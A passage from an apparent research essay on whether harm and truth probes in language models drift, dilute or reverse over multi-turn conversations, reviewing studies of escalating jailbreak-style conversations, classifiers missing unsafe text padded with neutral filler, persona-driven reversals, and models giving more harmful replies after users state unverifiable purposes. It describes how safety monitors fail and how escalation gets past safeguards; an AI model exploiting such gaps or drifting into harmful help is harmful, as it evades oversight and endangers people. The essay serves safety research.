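Google's tests on Gemini show that a probe's results can depend heavily on how its token scores are combined. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe on data that included conversations escalating toward cyberattacks, but chose its threshold using only short inputs. When the probe averaged its scores over all the tokens, it missed 14 percent of short attacks and 63 percent of escalating ones. A version that used the highest running average missed 5 percent of the escalating attacks, but it raised false alarms on 75 percent of harmless conversations about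 security, compared with 8 percent for the simple average. A researcher might conclude from the first version that the harm signal fades in conversations, or from the second that it becomes too strong.

### Scores that move in harmless conversations

For a shift of the whole scale to explain the disagreement, harm scores would have to move in harmless conversations as well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, found that they do. They studied models that use software tools over many steps and measured how far each step moved the activations along a direction that separates harmful steps from harmless ones. Adding up the movements gives

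A = (h_now − h_start) · u

where h_start and h_now are the activations at the beginning and after the latest step, and u is the direction. The total is therefore just the current score minus the starting score.

In one set of tasks, about a quarter of the steps contained harmful instructions. The highest total reached in each task separated harmful from harmless tasks poorly, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.71 across six models. Harmless steps also moved the activations along the direction, and over many steps these small movements hid the harmful ones. The average harmless movement varied with how far along the task was. The total peaked at the first step in 17 to 100 percent of harmful tasks, depending on the model.

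Wang, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the direction so that the average harmless step scored zero, and removed the main ways in which harmless steps differ from one another. This raised the AUROC to between 0.90 and 0.98. Before the correction, ordinary movement had varied enough between these tasks to distort the ranking too. In another set of tasks, where every turn contributed to the harm, the original direction already worked almost perfectly. How much ordinary movement distorts the measurement therefore depends on how strong and frequent the harmful steps are.

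Scores can also shift upward. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes a detector that uses a different internal signal, with a threshold set using artificial three-turn dialogues. On real conversations, the detector raised false alarms 91 percent of the time. The paper recommends comparing attacks with realistic harmless conversations, ideally of the same length.

A harmful passage can lose influence as the text around it grows. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed unsafe passages in neutral Wikipedia text and tested whether safety classifiers caught them. As the text grew from 256 words to about 32,000, the average share of unsafe passages caught fell from 76 to 25 percent. When copies of the unsafe passage filled the space instead, the share fell only from 85 to 68 percent. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution rather than length. In six classifiers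 examined more closely, the score for "unsafe" relative to "safe" dropped as the neutral text grew.

Dilution can begin at the length of a fairly short chat. Llama Guard 3 caught 66 percent of the unsafe passages at 256 words and 38 percent at 1,024. These classifiers give one verdict on a whole text, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues apply their probe to each token of the response separately, so dilution may affect it less. Dilution is still a plausible explanation for some of the fading, and it doesn't involve escalation or a running baseline.

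### Reading the response or the request

Another possible explanation is that the two studies measured the harm signal at different points. The signal might persist at the end of the user's message but fade in the model's response. For example, a model might represent a request as harmful, answer it anyway, and process its own answer as ordinary helpful text.

The best evidence against this is that Chua and colleagues found the opposite pattern for some disguised requests. The harm signal became strong only once the response had begun, so response tokens can evidently carry a strong signal. With two of the three disguises they tested, the signal in the response was about as strong as in responses to openly harmful requests. With the third, which hides the request in computer code, the signal was weaker but still distinct from that of harmless responses.

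All of these requests were single messages, so a long history might still weaken the signal in responses specifically. A more basic problem is that Husieva and Alvarez never measured responses, and Bullwinkel and colleagues never measured the end of the user's message. The existing data can't rule out that either team would have found the other's result by moving its probe.

### A fixed direction or a refitted one

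The activations might also continue to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but along a new direction. In that case, a probe fitted to the old direction would miss the signal, and refitting it would recover the signal. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probe on single exchanges and applied it unchanged to longer conversations, while Husieva and Alvarez got their best results with a direction fitted to the final turns of conversations.

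A close parallel is whether a model's activations show that it lacks the information to answer a question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on single questions and then applied them to 423 conversations in which the user gave the details of a task one turn at a time. In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, these probes had AUROCs of 0.20 to 0.55, no better than chance and sometimes ranking the turns backwards. Probes trained on conversations reached 0.925 to 0.935, and the directions they learned were 57 to 81 degrees away from the space spanned by the single-question directions.

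This shows that a signal can seem to vanish in conversation because the direction no longer fits. But Kamiński and colleagues also found that the refitted probes had little advantage over a classifier that used only the text. Counting words in the user's messages gave an AUROC of 0.91. The turn's position in the conversation alone gave 0.934, because a conversation is more likely to be complete near its end. When they compared only turns at the same position, the probes and the word counter did about equally well.

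A refitted harm direction could also succeed by learning what the later stages of an escalating conversation look like. Husieva and Alvarez fitted their final-turn direction to late messages, so it isn't surprising that it worked best on them. It also transferred unevenly between the three methods of escalation, and directions fitted to different methods had low to moderate cosine similarity. Each direction may have partly captured the style of its method, although the same harm might also take different forms in different conversations.

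Refitting can't fully explain the disagreement, because separation also generally improved at later turns along the single-message direction, though less than along the refitted one. The fixed direction therefore still ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones. It may have given both kinds lower scores at later turns, but the published AUROCs would not show this.

### More explicit requests

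Husieva and Alvarez suggest a simpler reason for the rise in AUROC, which is that late messages may state the harmful goal more openly. This would explain their result without any change in how the model judges harm. It would not explain Bullwinkel and colleagues' result, because they kept the words of the response fixed.

Removing the history generally lowered the AUROC, so the earlier turns must contribute something beyond the explicit wording in the last message. In many cases they probably supply the subject of the request, for example when a message asks for more detail about the previous answer. As with the padlock, a harm score that rises for this reason is anchored.

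The history could also help simply by revealing more about each conversation's topic. Husieva and Alvarez computed their directions using pairs of goals on the same topic, but their test goals were not paired this way. The harmful test goals included weapons and fraud, while the harmless ones included cooking a turkey and Napoleon's invasion of Russia. If a direction still carried some information about topic, it would separate these conversations better as each one said more about its subject.

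Explicit wording and a falling scale could easily occur together. In the example with scores of −1 and −4, the harmful messages might have become more explicit by the later turns, widening the gap, while the length of the conversation lowered every score. This combination fits both studies without any change in the model's ability to tell harmful from harmless. It is the simplest explanation so far, but the evidence that scores drift in harmless conversations comes from other models and tasks.

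### An experiment to decide the matter

A decisive experiment would keep the text fixed, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did, and include harmless comparisons, as Husieva and Alvarez did. It would need pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, on the same topic and in similar words. Each request would have to make sense by itself, so that the history could not change what it was about. Researchers would test both requests in each pair with no history and after three histories of equal length: an escalating conversation, a harmless conversation on the same topic, and unrelated filler.

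Let H be the average score of the harmful requests and B the average score of the harmless ones. If the subscript e stands for the escalating history and n for the harmless history on the same topic, then

fading specific to harm = (H_n − H_e) − (B_n − B_e)

This subtracts any fall that harmless requests share. Suppose H is +1 after the harmless history and −1 after the escalating one, while B is −1 after the first and −4 after the second. The harmful score has fallen by 2 and the harmless score by 3, so the result is −1. The two kinds of request are now further apart, although a threshold of 0 misses all the harmful ones. If B had stayed at −1, the result would be +2 and the two averages would be equal after the escalating history.

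Researchers would need to compute these scores along a direction from single messages and along one refitted to other conversations, both at the end of the request and over a fixed response. A classifier that sees only the text would show how much of the refitted direction's success comes from wording. The main possible results have different explanations:

| Result after the escalating history | Most likely explanation |
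|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests fall by the same amount | The whole scale has shifted |
| Only harmful requests fall, along both directions | The harm signal has faded |
| Only harmful requests fall along the single-message direction, but the refitted one still separates them | The signal has changed form |
| Scores are just as low after the other two histories of the same length | Length or dilution, not escalation |

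*ALTSTEER* (2026) already includes a small test that holds the request fixed. A detector linked to refusal responded to 93.0 percent of harmful requests on their own, and to 89.5 percent of the same requests after one harmless exchange on a related topic. Bullwinkel and colleagues usually saw much more fading after adding a single turn. But the exchange added in *ALTSTEER* was not part of an escalation, and the detector may reflect the model's plan to refuse more than its judgment of harm.

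Husieva and Alvarez ran the same final messages with and without their history, so they may already have data that would narrow the question. Comparing the average scores of the harmful and harmless messages across the two conditions would show whether the whole scale moves. It would not fully settle the question, because many of the messages depend on the history for their meaning.

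## Can an internal direction reverse its meaning within one conversation?

Lowering the threshold can correct a uniform drop in harm scores, but not a reversal. If harmless messages began to score higher than harmful ones, any threshold low enough to flag the harmful messages would flag the harmless ones too.

Lampinen and colleagues found reversals of this kind in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. One was the "ethics" direction that reversed in the opposite-day conversation. Most of their experiments concerned factuality rather than ethics, and several used much more natural conversations.

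### Scoring both answers to a question

The experiments used yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct, which made "yes" and "no" correct equally often. Without that balance, a direction that only separated the two words could have been mistaken for a factuality direction.

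Gemma then processed each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", as though it had given that answer. Lampinen and colleagues recorded the activations at the answer, so they could see how the model represents even an answer it would not give.

They found the direction with logistic regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant c that best predict whether an answer is correct. If h is the list of activations for answer a to question q, the score is

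φ(q, a) = w · h + c

and the estimated probability that the answer is correct is 1 / (1 + e^(−φ)). They fitted the weights to 90 percent of a set of general questions and kept the rest for testing.

If a⁺ is the correct answer to a question and a⁻ the incorrect one, the *margin* for a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Suppose there are two questions. With no conversation history, the correct answers score 3 and 2 and the incorrect ones score −2 and −1, so the total margin is 5 + 3 = 8. After a conversation, the correct answers score −1 and 1 and the incorrect ones score 2 and 0, so the total margin is −3 + 1 = −2. The total is negative even though the direction still ranks the second question's answers correctly. A negative total therefore means that the direction misranks the answers overall, but some questions may not have flipped.

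Like AUROC, the margin is unaffected by any shift that moves both answers equally. Such a shift can happen alongside a reversal. In one of the conversations below, all the answers moved somewhat toward the non-factual side, and the correct and incorrect ones also swapped order.

### Answering in opposites

The opposite-day instruction alone weakened the separation between correct and incorrect answers, and the two inverted examples that followed reversed it. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent, so its behaviour reversed too. A second model, Qwen3 14B, showed the same reversals for factuality and ethics, with more noise.

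This need not mean that the model stopped tracking which answers are correct. Let t be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, and let r be +1 when the conversation calls for correct answers and −1 when it calls for opposite ones. The training examples have no conversation history, so r is always +1 and r·t equals t. A direction that tracks r·t will therefore look like a perfect factuality direction until opposite day, when all its scores change sign. The direction still represents whether an answer is the one the conversation calls for, so only the researcher's label for it has become wrong.

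Lampinen and colleagues addressed this by adding opposite-day versions of the general factual questions to the training set, labeled according to the real facts. A direction that tracks r·t misclassifies these examples, so the regression has to fit a direction closer to t. They did this for factuality but not for ethics.

### Reversal on the topic of the conversation

They then tried the more robust direction on two longer conversations. One was part of a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. The other was a role-play about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions, in which the model makes increasingly strange claims and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma had not written either conversation. The researchers put the original model's lines in Gemma's turns and asked their questions at various points.

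The table gives the accuracy of Gemma's own answers in each setting, where the researchers reported it.

| Questions about | No history | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

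The margins changed in a similar way, staying roughly the same for general questions but becoming negative for questions on the conversation's topic. Training on one kind of inversion had evidently not kept the direction from reversing under others. In the notation above, r can differ between topics, and opposite day reverses it for all topics at once.

The chakra result is the stronger of the two. Whether a language model has experiences is disputed, so a change in the model's answers about this may be a change of opinion.

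Several variations narrow down what causes the reversal:

- When Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation, the result was similar.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker.
- When the chakra conversation gained a final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin on chakra questions moved a good way back but did not become positive.
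- After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the model had written at the user's request, the margins barely moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had more effect, but still much less than the consciousness conversation.

The stories suggest that unusual content isn't enough by itself, and that it matters whether the model presents the content as its own view or as fiction. But there were only two stories, and only the second shares a topic with one of the conversations.

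The reversals were somewhat weaker in the smaller, 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues note that the smallest model may be worse at using a long context. If so, a conversation can mislead probes most in the models that follow it best.

How stably a direction represents general facts depends partly on how researchers find it. One method that needs no labelled answers often misranked even general questions after a long conversation.

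Reversals can also affect steering. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a different direction, just before the answer, to predict whether the answer would be "yes". Steering along it made Gemma answer "yes" to chakra questions more often with no conversation history, but less often after the chakra conversation. On consciousness questions, steering had much the same effect before and after the conversation. An intervention that pushes a model toward caution at the start of a conversation could therefore push it away from caution later, although nobody has shown this for caution or harm.

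### How close the evidence comes to harm

The ethics result comes only from opposite-day conversations. The direction was trained without inverted conversations and probably tracked the expected answer. The test also scored the words "yes" and "no" after a question, whereas a harm probe usually reads a request or a full response. The result does not show that a harm direction would reverse in an ordinary conversation, or in one that escalates.

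The study by Husieva and Alvarez gives some evidence that an internal direction would not reverse its meaning within a conversation. If their single-message direction had reversed, its AUROC would have fallen below 0.5 at later turns, but it generally rose.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found, in the same Gemma model, a reversal that does involve harm, though along a direction for preference. The researchers had Gemma choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, worked out a value for each task from the choices, and trained a probe to predict that value. They then applied the probe to 500 harmful tasks and 500 harmless tasks on the same topics, each with a response that carried out the task. On average, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones for the ordinary assistant, but 1.15 higher when a prompt gave the model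 an evil persona.

A probe trained on a separate model's summary of the same text did not reverse. It scored harmful tasks 3.23 lower for the assistant and 1.01 lower for the evil persona, so a description of the content alone did not produce the reversal.

The direction seems to have kept its meaning. Steering along it made the evil persona more evil, and raising one task's score while lowering another's made all six personas tested much more likely to choose the first. This suggests that the direction tracks what the current character favours, and that harmful tasks moved from one end of it to the other. Someone who had labelled it "harmless" after testing only the assistant would have thought its meaning had reversed.

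Less extreme personas have little effect on ordinary moral judgments. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as telling a supervisor about a real illness and lying about one. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a one-sentence instruction to respond as a liberal or a conservative. The probes still classified about 99 percent of ordinary actions correctly, but on contested subjects such as abortion and gun ownership, their results differed greatly between the two personas. For actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3 and 21 percent under the liberal persona, depending on the type of probe, and between 67 and 97 percent under the conservative one.

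The 99 percent figure is weaker evidence that the direction is stable than it seems. Liberals and conservatives both disapprove of lying to get out of work, so there is no reason to expect either persona to change how the model represents it. The evil persona is a harder test, and the order reversed under that persona.

### Playing a role

Lampinen and colleagues think the reversals are consistent with role-play. A language model can continue text in the voice of many characters, and the conversation indicates which one is speaking. On this account, the activations reflect what that character would treat as true or acceptable, while the model's knowledge stays intact. That would explain why the margin could swing back within a single turn when the speaker changed.

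For harm, this predicts a full reversal only when the current character favours harm, as the evil persona does. Most escalating conversations instead lead the model to play an assistant that sees nothing wrong with the next step. The gap in scores between harmful and harmless requests might then shrink, but there would be no reason to expect harmful requests to score below harmless ones.

An experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests how a role might persist from turn to turn. Qwen 3 32B had taken on a mystical persona in an earlier conversation and, when asked who it was, called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. The experimenters then edited the stored activations of its past replies along the Assistant Axis, Anthropic's name for a direction that tracks how closely a character resembles the trained assistant. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but the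 model now called itself a language model every time. Its answer evidently depended on the stored activations of its earlier replies as well as their text. This is a preliminary result from one conversation.

The main evidence against the role-play account is that playing a part sometimes changes very little inside the model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. They used truth probes to score false claims the character would have believed, such as Darwin's view that light travels through an ether, and compared them with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

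With a detailed prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time. The claims the character believed scored slightly less false than the other claims, but stayed close to them and did not cross to the true side. The result was the same when the prompt was replaced with up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, a format closer to a conversation history.

Role-play reversed the factuality margins in one study but hardly moved the truth scores in the other. The chakra and consciousness conversations in the first study made claims about the subjects of the test questions, while the facts about Darwin's life in the second did not include a claim that the ether exists. A reversal may require the conversation to take a position on the question being tested, which would also explain why the margins for general facts did not reverse. The two studies also used different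 models and read different tokens, although Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they placed the claims in the model's own turn.

### Updating a belief about the situation

A second account treats the conversation as evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that a model weighs two hypotheses about its context, for instance that the replies come from a ruthless personality or that they do not. Each example in the context shifts the balance. If N is the number of examples that fit the ruthless personality, the log-odds in its favour are

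L = b + γ·N^(1 − α) + s

Here b is the model's starting belief, γ is the weight of the evidence, α makes later examples count for less, and s is the effect of any steering. When the log-odds L are 0, the two hypotheses are equally likely. The probability of the ruthless hypothesis is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that b is −6, γ is 1, α is 0.5 and there is no steering, so the log-odds are L = −6 + √N. The probability is about 2 percent after 4 examples, 12 percent after 16, 50 percent after 36 and 88 percent after 64. Behaviour barely changes at first and then changes quickly, though each example adds slightly less evidence than the one before. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the probability reaches 50 percent after 16 examples instead of 36.

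Bigelow and colleagues fitted this formula to Llama 3.1 8B, using up to 128 examples of answers that matched a given persona. Three of the personas were harmful. The formula's predictions for held-out steering strengths correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. However, the examples for each persona all supported the same hypothesis, there were only two hypotheses, and the formula worked best on behaviour averaged over many contexts. They also inferred the "belief" from the model's answers, and did not use a probe to check whether a truth or harm direction reversed at the crossover.

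Three exchanges are very unlikely to have convinced Gemma that most basic science is wrong, but they could easily have convinced it that this conversation calls for wrong answers. If the belief that changed is about which character is speaking, this account is largely the same as the role-play account. Unlike role-play, it predicts that the strength of the evidence should matter and that the model's starting belief should resist weak evidence.

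For harm, that means it should take more contrary evidence to change the judgment of a clearly harmful request than of a borderline one, much as verdicts on clearly bad items held in Sid-Ali's experiment. The change should also look sudden from outside. The new judgment is anchored if the evidence bears on the facts, as the lost key ring does for the padlock, but the change is drift if the evidence only shows that this speaker has approved everything so far.

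Truth probes give this account mixed support. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that a claim's score depends on relevant premises in the context. Moving a premise along the truth direction also moved related claims, as expected if the model were drawing inferences from the premise. But irrelevant context also had a sizeable effect on a claim's score, which would not happen if the model were reasoning carefully.

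### Features whose meaning changes over time

The remaining explanation is that it is a mistake to assume a direction has one fixed meaning throughout a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) examined this assumption in sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of separate features and treat each token as if it were independent of the ones before it. The paper's measurements contradict that independence. Up to 80 percent of the variation in a token's activations was predictable from the activations of the previous 500 tokens, and the number of dimensions in use grew as the text went on.

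Lubana and colleagues therefore built a tool that splits each activation into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new. In chats, the predictable part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, and in stories it followed the sequence of events. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part scored 0.75 against the slow-changing part of the model's activations, while the standard tools scored 0.35 to 0.37. The training data for a probe fitted to single messages lacks most of this slow-changing material. They did not test whether truth or harm directions reverse.

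There is more direct evidence that context changes internal directions and how they relate to each other. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to assess truth changed the direction a probe learned. According to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, models encode the same trait differently under different personas. Kozlowski and colleagues measured where 9,493 common words fell on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis. With no persona, the two axes were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Words on the liberal side tended to fall on the good side under the liberal persona (a correlation of 0.75), and words on the conservative side tended to do so under the conservative persona (0.79).

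These rearrangements also affected the model's behaviour. When Kozlowski and colleagues steered the model along one axis and asked it to rate words on another, the resulting changes in its ratings matched the active persona's arrangement better than the opposite persona's.

A fixed direction can also fail when a belief changes smoothly. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a small Llama model long lists of random numbers, from which it inferred their average and spread. The activations for different averages lay along a curve, and a probe that could tell an average of 300 from one of 350 became less useful further along it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) likewise reports that probes fitted to one random process worked well on similar processes but poorly on dissimilar ones. An arch shows how this could produce a reversal.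 Someone crossing it from left to right climbs the first half and descends the second, so a probe that had learned on the first half to treat "up" as forward would get the order backwards on the second.

On this account, a harm direction fitted to single messages should become unreliable as the context moves away from its training data, and refitting it in context should restore the order of the scores. Kamiński and colleagues found this pattern in probes for missing information, some of which ranked conversation turns backwards until the researchers refitted them.

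### Telling the explanations apart

The accounts overlap, because a model might infer who is speaking, represent answers as that speaker would see them, and thereby change what a fixed direction measures. But they predict different results if someone edits or replaces a conversation that has already reversed the order of harmful and harmless requests along that direction.

| Change to the conversation | Playing a role | Updating a belief | Changing features |
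|---|---|---|---|
| The model drops the character in its last reply | The order recovers at once | The order recovers if the reply outweighs the earlier evidence | The order may stay wrong until someone refits the direction |
| The same text appears as a document from the user | Much less effect | The same effect, if the text is equally good evidence | Roughly the same effect |
| Unrelated text of equal length replaces it | No effect | No effect | The scores may still be distorted |

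The swings during the argument about consciousness fit role-play best, although the model's belief about who is speaking could change just as fast. Recovery was incomplete after the model criticised its own replies, which fits belief updating better because the earlier evidence was still in the context. General facts stayed stable through both long conversations, and this counts against distortion from length alone.

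Bullwinkel and colleagues made the closest observation about harm, but role-play explains it less well. Their harm readings hardly changed when they put the whole conversation in one user message, which left none of the earlier text in the model's own turns. But the message still showed an assistant that had agreed to every step, and the model may have picked up the role from that. They also took readings only for harmful responses, so they couldn't have detected a reversal.

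## When should context change a verdict about harm?

A model could avoid drift by ignoring earlier messages, but it would then misjudge cases like the padlock, where those messages determine whether the request is harmful. We therefore need a way to tell which parts of a conversation supply relevant facts.

### Facts that a conversation can reveal

The most obvious of these facts is the person's purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which describes a safety-training method introduced with GPT-5, opens with a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person asking could be planning a July 4th show, working on a school project or building explosives, so OpenAI calls such questions *dual-use*.

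OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version tells models to refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but to describe common methods in general terms to a shop owner who wants to look out for them (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI accepts that a thief could misuse the second answer. A good purpose doesn't justify every kind of help, though. If someone wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should decline and suggest legitimate ways to deal with the delay.

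Authority and consent can matter as much as purpose. A company may install monitoring software on its own laptops with its employees' knowledge. A jealous husband might ask for help with the same software in the same words as the company, but he may not secretly install it on his wife's phone.

The audience can also change whether something is harmful. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German news site for IT professionals, describes an example from the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. A woman tells the model she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The model may use the information in a private reply to her, but the draft must not reveal it. The user's vulnerability matters too. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17,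 on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults.

A conversation's history can show that requests that are harmless separately are harmful together. Suppose a user asks when an evening class ends, which streets lead from the gym to a certain address, and then which of those streets are quiet at night. Anyone could find the answers on a timetable and a map. But if an earlier message mentions a former girlfriend who attends the class and has cut off contact, the answers together would help the user follow her. None of the questions is worse than the one before, so a model that judged each one separately could miss the danger.

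### What should not count by itself

Some features of a conversation shouldn't change a verdict unless they reveal something else relevant to harm. The order in which someone mentions three facts doesn't alter the facts. Saying "I'm a nurse" four times is no better evidence than saying it once, and asking politely for a poison doesn't make the request less dangerous.

The model's own earlier concessions shouldn't by themselves change its verdict on a later request. Wrongly helping at turn five is no reason to help at turn six, and if helping was right, the model can check whether the same reasons apply to the new request.

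Each of these features can still be evidence of something relevant. A desperate tone may suggest that the user is in danger. Order matters when a user makes a correction, such as asking about a medicine for a child and then saying that it is for an adult. Earlier replies matter because they determine what the user already knows. If the model has explained nine steps of a ten-step process, explaining the last one gives the user the whole process, whether or not the model should have explained the others. The content of the earlier replies is therefore relevant, but the model's decision to give them is not a reason to agree again.

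### The restatement test

This distinction suggests a test. A researcher can write a single message containing the last request in a conversation and every relevant fact from the history, including what the user has already received, but not the sequence of turns. The researcher can then give this message to the model in a fresh conversation and check whether its verdict is the same as in the original.

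Let V₀ be the model's rating of the request with no history, V_f its rating with the facts restated, and V_h its rating at the end of the original conversation. The total effect of the history then has two parts:

V_h − V₀ = (V_f − V₀) + (V_h − V_f)

The first bracket is the effect of the facts, and the second is the effect of everything else about the conversation. Suppose a user has spent twelve turns discussing a novel about a swindler and now asks for a message that would persuade a lonely widower to send money. In this invented example, the model rates the harm as 8 out of 10 with no history, 6 when the restatement mentions the novel, and 3 in the original conversation. The history lowers the rating by 5 points, of which the facts explain 2 and the other 3 look like drift.

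For this test, a restatement has to remove the conversation's order, tone and earlier concessions as well as the boundaries between turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues, and Husieva and Alvarez, removed only the boundaries when they put a whole conversation into one user message, because they kept the text unchanged.

### Where the test fails

The test can separate the effect of the facts from the effect of their sequence only after someone decides which facts belong in the restatement. One person might include the user's claim to be a novelist, while another might leave it out because nobody can check it. If the model's verdict differs between their versions, the test can't show which version is right.

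The sequence of messages can also be evidence of intent. A user might ask how to unlock a phone, saying it is his own. After a refusal, he says it belonged to his late mother. After another, he says he is a police officer. A restatement containing only the latest claim would describe a police officer with a locked phone and omit the changes in his story, which are the best reason to doubt him.

The remedy is to state what the sequence shows, for example that the user has given three incompatible explanations, changing his story after each refusal. But too many such details turn the restatement back into a transcript. A reasonable rule is to include a detail about the sequence only if the writer can say what it is evidence of.

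This rule allows escalation to affect the verdict, because steady movement toward a harmful goal may be evidence that the user intended to reach it. The escalation may also be innocent, since people often move from general questions to specific ones. But if it is evidence of anything, it should usually make a judge more cautious, whereas a running baseline makes the judge less cautious.

A changed verdict can also have causes other than drift:

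- The restatement may use blunter words than the conversation did. Sachdeva's experiments, in which changing a story's point of view flipped many verdicts, suggest comparing several restatements before blaming the history.
- The model may have lost track of a fact that the restatement brings back, as may have happened in the medical conversations studied by Jamil and Schmitt. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT also truncates conversations that grow too long, so a model may be unable to see an early message at all.

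An unchanged verdict doesn't prove good judgment either, because a model that refuses everything or ignores all context will pass. Researchers would therefore also need cases in which the facts *should* change the verdict, to check that V_f differs from V₀ there.

### How much to trust an unverified claim

A restatement can only repeat what a user has claimed, and a chat model usually can't check whether the claim is true. Probability theory gives a simple account of how much such a claim should count:

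odds of misuse after the claim = odds before × P(claim | misuse) / P(claim | honest use)

The fraction compares how often dishonest and honest users make the claim. Suppose 1,000 people ask a dual-use question and 20 of them intend harm. If 40 percent of the honest users and 20 percent of the dishonest ones mention a school project, then 392 honest users and 4 dishonest ones make the claim. About 1 percent of the people who make the claim intend harm, compared with 2 percent of everyone who asks.

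Now suppose that dishonest users learn that the claim works, and all 20 start making it. The chance of misuse among people who mention a school project rises to almost 5 percent, so the claim becomes a slight reason for suspicion. Repeating it adds almost no evidence in either case, because anyone willing to say it once will probably say it again.

The severity of the possible harm also matters. Context that halves the chance of misuse might justify a general answer about shoplifting, but it wouldn't justify help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because half of an enormous expected harm is still enormous. This is one argument for limits that no stated purpose can change.

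OpenAI applies similar reasoning to political persuasion. In an example from the 2025 Spec, a 41-year-old father describes himself and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. Although he may well be telling the truth, the model should offer general arguments rather than ones tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule against targeted manipulation by pretending to be the target.

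### When users explain a harmless purpose

Some models become much more helpful when a user explains a harmless purpose. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with 398 requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that they are taking a marketing course.

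Another model played the user and followed a script for each message. In some conversations, the user explained the harmless purpose of the request at least once. In others of the same length, the user only objected, reworded the request or said something like "I see". For each request, Zheng and colleagues listed about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose. They measured how many of these the tested model supplied, and had another model rate the harmfulness of every reply from 1 to 5.

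The table shows averages of the 14 models' published scores. In the conversations, an item counts if any reply supplies it, and the harm score is that of the worst reply.

| What the model saw | Useful information supplied | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 24% | 1.7 |
| The request and its purpose in one message | 53% | 2.1 |
| A conversation with no explanation | 35% | 2.4 |
| A conversation with an explanation | 60% | 3.2 |

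Conversations that included an explanation of the purpose produced 25 percentage points more useful information than conversations of the same length without one. A model that ignored context would have shown no such difference.

The condition with the request and purpose in one message is close to a restatement test. It produced nearly as much useful information as the conversations with an explanation, but its harm score was much lower. The sequence of turns could have made the models more permissive than the purpose alone justified. However, the score records the worst reply, and a conversation gives a model several chances to produce a harmful one. Some follow-up messages also asked about related topics. A fairer test would compare the last reply in each conversation with the reply to a restated version of the last request.

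Harmful replies increased much more in some models than in others. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of conversations containing a harmful reply (a score of 4 or more) rose from 7.9 percent after the opening request to 12.2 percent by the end of conversations with an explanation. With Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 9.4 to 65.0 percent. Qwen also supplied more useful information, covering 75 percent of the checklist compared with Claude's 50 percent. But GPT-5-mini supplied as much as Qwen and gave harmful replies in only 27.0 percent of conversations, so greater helpfulness doesn't require an increase in harm as large as Qwen's.

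Zheng and colleagues also compared individual messages. When the user explained the purpose without repeating the request, the next reply supplied 16.4 points more useful information than the model's average reply, and its harm score was 0.32 higher. When the user repeated the request with the purpose added, the gain in useful information was 14.9 points, but the harm score was 0.84 higher. Both kinds of message reveal the purpose, so repeating the request may account for the larger increase in harm.

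Replies to users who objected without giving new information were 7.1 points less useful than average and no less harmful. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as models penalising frustrated users. But unusually useful replies to explanations raised the average, so replies to almost any other message would tend to fall below it. The result does suggest that these models responded more to information than to insistence, as an anchored judge should.

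All the users in this benchmark had harmless purposes by design, so a model that accepted every explanation would score well on usefulness. But a dishonest user could give the same explanation about a marketing course in exactly the same words. The harm scores provide some protection, because they count harmful content whatever the user intended.

### Do models and people respond to the same context?

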